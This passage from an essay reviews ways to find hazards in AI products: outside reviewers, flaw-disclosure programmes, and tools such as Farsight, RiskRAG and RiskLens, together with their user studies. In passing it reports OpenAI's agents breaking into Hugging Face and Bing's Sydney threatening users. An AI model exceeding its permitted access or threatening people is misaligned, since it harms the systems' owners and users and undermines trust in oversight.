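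Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The argument about friendship is weaker, because METR has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen, including the one about the early warning threshold. METR's criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement, because a reviewer with friends at the company and a wish to be invited back has little reason to invent a fault but some reason to accept a reassuring explanation.

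### Protection for people who report flaws

Most outsiders are never invited to test a company's system. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a chatbot may have broken the company's terms of use by looking for it, and could lose their account or face a legal threat. The company may also have no channel for reports that aren't about security in the narrow sense. Even a report sent through the right channel can stall, as OpenAI's first responses to outside researchers this summer showed.

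*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. Developers would open their disclosure programmes to a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to every company it might concern, because the same flaw often affects several models. Such a system could have prompted Amazon and Kairos to check their own products when the first audit of face analysis came out.

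None of this forces a developer to act on a report, but it would create the dated, specific record that the test of obviousness requires. A complaint like Deepa Gupta's about Sydney could also reach someone whose job was to reproduce it.

A shared record could also help settle whether outsiders see more than insiders, if it kept the rejected reports. Atefi and colleagues counted only valid reports, and the 4–5% figure for bounties has no counterpart for in-house testers, who presumably also raise many concerns that come to nothing. METR's list of withdrawn objections covers one side of one review. For a fair comparison, a developer could log every concern that its own staff and outsiders raise about the same release, have people who don't know who raised each concern judge it, and compare the number of confirmed hazards and the hours spent on unconfirmed ones.

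## Do incident records and AI tools help developers think of more?

Developers can look up other companies' failures at any time, whereas outsiders need an invitation to review an unreleased system. A team building a refund agent could search an incident database for similar products that went wrong, or ask a language model who the agent might harm. The team's hazard list would then no longer depend only on what its members remember. According to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), both approaches use realistic examples to widen the range of consequences people consider. Survey results give some reason to expect this to work, since most of the developers who saw malicious use named on a survey immediately agreed that it mattered.

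### From a product description to a list of hazards

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), an early tool, combines a language model with paid participants. The user describes a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants, and names some possible failures, such as rejecting a qualified person. GPT-3 lists the groups of people affected, including those affected indirectly, such as the applicant's family. For each pairing of a group with a failure, the tool writes the start of a short story that puts the reader in that group's place. GPT-3 and the participants then finish the story by describing the harm. Trials on five systems produced 4,113 examples of harm.

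*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows the warnings where developers write prompts, the instructions that turn a general model into a translator or a tutor. The software finds incident reports similar in meaning to the prompt and lists them in a sidebar. A language model also suggests uses for the product, the people each use affects and how it could harm them. These suggestions appear in a tree that the developer can edit.

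Some of the researchers who counted Hugging Face's model cards also built a tool that draws on them. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's description and retrieves the most similar entries from 649 recorded incidents and from the cards with original risk sections. GPT-4o then adapts the risks to the new model and drops those that don't apply. The tool's report matches the remaining risks to likely uses and possible fixes, starting with risks that affect many uses or have already caused harm.

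Similar wording can be a poor guide to relevance. For a digital wallet, a text search picked out a dispute over the images Adobe had used to train a model. The newest tool, which Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) describe in *RiskLens*, instead found a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. GPT-4o describes every product and each of 2,034 incidents by eight attributes, including the technology, the field of use and the intended users. The score for a product and an incident is

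score = σ(Σ *β*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + *β*ₜ*s* + *b*),

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if the two match on attribute *i* and 0 if they don't, *s* is the similarity of their descriptions, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The software learned the weights *β* and the constant *b* from GPT-4o's ratings of product–incident pairs. A match on technology counts most (1.18) and a match on how people interact with the product counts least (0.49). The developer sees the top five incidents, each with a scenario for the new product and some suggested fixes.

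GPT-4o judged this method's choice more relevant than the text search's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). But the method had learned from GPT-4o's ratings, so the result partly measures how well GPT-4o's judgements agree with its earlier ratings. The researchers' judgements matched GPT-4o's on 43 of 50 pairs, which supports the finding about relevance but doesn't show that developers find more hazards.

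### More hazards, better hazards and changed designs

A tool can make a hazard list longer without making it better, and even a better list may not change the product. The table covers the user studies of these tools and an experiment from *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) that compared teams with and without an AI assistant.

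| Study | Participants | Compared with | Number of hazards | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 9 responsible-AI professionals | Nothing | Not counted | Some hazards they thought they would have missed |
| Wang and colleagues | 42 Google staff | A written guide | About 4 more per person | No clear difference |
| Rao and colleagues | 115 developers, designers and media staff | The original model card | Developers and designers named more | Developers and designers gave better reasons |
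| Govers and colleagues, chatbot companion | 54 people across both topics | The same workshop without AI | 96 against 80 | Higher ratings |
| Govers and colleagues, kidney allocation | As above | As above | 46 against 42 | Little difference |
| Tang and colleagues | 21 students and researchers | Their own earlier plan | Not counted | Higher self-ratings |

The Google study also tested how well people could identify harms without help after using the tool. Participants listed harms from an email summariser unaided, then used Farsight, a simpler version of it, or the guide to consider a filter for toxic text, and finally listed harms from an article summariser unaided. In the second unaided test, people who had used Farsight found an average of 2.4 more harms than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version found 3.0 more. The guide made almost no difference. Before using the tools,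 most participants started from ways the software could fail. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use it. The study doesn't show whether this useful habit lasts, because the final test followed immediately and involved a very similar product.

The study provides weaker evidence about the quality of the harms than about their number. Seven raters scored the harms for likelihood and severity, but they barely agreed. When one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood at 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality. If average quality did stay the same, the longer lists were still an improvement because they contained more serious harms.

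Participants rated the panel of past incidents lower than Farsight's other features. For a maths tutor, the panel showed general articles about chatbots inventing facts. The model's suggestions may therefore have helped more than the incident records.

The workshops are closer to how a company would draw up a list, because people worked in teams. Their assistant, which ran on GPT-4.1, gave hints on request, grouped the team's notes and looked up incidents. Raters found the assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible and more severe. However, the design implies only three workshops on each side for the chatbot and two for kidney allocation, so one talkative group could account for the difference in numbers.

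Govers and colleagues also noticed that the AI mostly suggested risks about what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about society and the long term. Developers' model cards already concentrate on faults in the model, so an assistant like this may mostly add the kind of risk that developers need least help finding. Teams tended to use it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that under pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said".

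None of these studies followed a product to see whether its design changed. The assisted kidney teams proposed 59 fixes and the others 29, but nobody had to build them. Rao and colleagues came closer to a real decision by asking people to choose between two AI models, first from short descriptions and again after reading about the risks. Among the 38 developers, 82% changed their choice after reading a RiskRAG report and 76% after reading the original card, a difference of about two people. Everyone also read about a related incident before choosing again, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of past incidents.

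The RiskLens study provides the weakest evidence on this question. Participants drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool, revised the plan and rated the new version higher on all 11 scales. They might also have rated a second attempt higher without the tool, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had neither a control group nor independent ratings.

### Comparing the task with the model

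Some hazards are easier to avoid before anyone builds the product. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, ask teams to compare the performance a task needs with the performance a model can realistically deliver. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, where the reader can usually work out what the caller meant, but not for a court transcript, where the exact words matter. A team that finds such a gap can change the task, for example by having a clerk correct the model's draft against the recording.

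The researchers developed the method from 774 cases, of which 261 involved harm. The others were 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. Including the others gives the method an advantage over accident inquiries, which look only at failures. The researchers used the cases to identify factors that make a mismatch more likely, such as poor data, and arranged these factors in seven charts that mark the risky combinations.

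But they left out deliberate misuse, so the charts won't prompt a team to think about voice fraud. They also tried the method on six case studies themselves instead of giving it to developers, so nobody knows whether it would lengthen or improve a real hazard list. And a model that performs well enough for its task can still be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they were good at hacking.

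### Failures missing from the records

Incident records should help most with hazards that are common in the news but rare on developers' lists, and malicious use is the clearest example. The model card for Google's flan-t5-large mentioned biased training data and harmful output. RiskRAG added malicious use, misinformation and several other risks. More of the Google participants considered misuse after using Farsight.

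The records can't include a failure that hasn't happened yet or that nobody reported. In June 2026, the most useful precedent for OpenAI's security staff was what their own colleagues had seen in May, which no public database could have contained. A company could fix this by adding its own near misses and closed support tickets to the collection it searches. That would also give the support engineer's observation another way to reach the safety team.

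Searching incident records by similarity can also miss useful cases. Before Microsoft opened the new Bing, a search for similar products would probably have turned up Tay, its earlier chatbot, but nothing in Tay's failure would have shown developers that Bing's chatbot, Sydney, might threaten users. The most instructive case may also come from an unrelated industry. Boeing's MCAS repeated a harmful command each time the pilots corrected it, and a refund agent that gets no confirmation may repeat a payment. The mechanisms are similar, but an airliner and an online shop would match on few of RiskLens's eight attributes.

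Participants' comments led Tang and colleagues to add 13 attributes, including the mechanism of failure. That attribute helps describe an incident, but a new product hasn't failed yet. To fill in the mechanism, GPT-4o has to predict how the product will fail, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

### Language models as hazard analysts

To measure how well a model lists hazards, researchers would have experts list a system's hazards independently, give the model the same documents, and count the hazards it found, missed and wrongly added. None of these studies did that. The closest figures come from Rao and colleagues, who checked RiskRAG's output against the risk sections of 215 popular model cards.

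When RiskRAG drew on the five most similar cards, it recovered 71% of the listed risks, and 32% of its own entries matched a listed risk. With 15 similar cards, those figures were 78% and 15%. If these averages held for a card with ten listed risks, the developer would read about 22 entries to find seven of the risks using five similar cards, and about 52 entries to find nearly eight using 15.

Many of the unmatched entries were valid. Rao and colleagues examined the ten most downloaded models and found that most of the retrieved risks were relevant but missing from the original card. The 71% is therefore a poor measure of how well the tool finds hazards that developers miss, because it measures how well the tool reproduces what they already write.

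Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had language models carry out STPA, a method for identifying when each command in a system would be unsafe. Their software creates a blank entry for every command and every type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. But a model also draws up the list of commands, and if it leaves one out, the software creates no entries for that command.

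Models from five companies produced between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, but there was no expert list to compare them with. In another test, the tool analysed its own design. A stronger pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 principles in its rulebook for good analysis, and a weaker pair recovered 12. Better models helped, but recovering these principles is not much like finding an expert's hazards, because the models' instructions appear to have included the principles. The paper also warns that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist and write requirements too vague to test. Someone has to catch these errors. The professionals who reviewed AHA!'s output similarly said that the tool replaces the work of thinking of harms with the work of checking them. At a minute each, checking its average of over 800 harms per system would take more than 13 hours.

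Checking one model's hazard list with a second model may help little if both were trained on much the same texts. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that biases in training data could carry over into the harms a model suggests. Suppose each model misses 30% of hazards. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 9%. But if the second model missed 80% of the hazards the first missed, adding it would only reduce the share missed from 30% to 24%.

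People may be a better complement. In the AHA! trials, GPT-3 and the volunteers found similar numbers of distinct harms but different kinds, so their combined list was more varied than either one alone. GPT-3 is obsolete and the balance has probably shifted, but the result is still a reason for a team to write its own list before seeing the model's. That way the team keeps ideas that the model's suggestions might have crowded out, and it can compare the lists to see what each missed.
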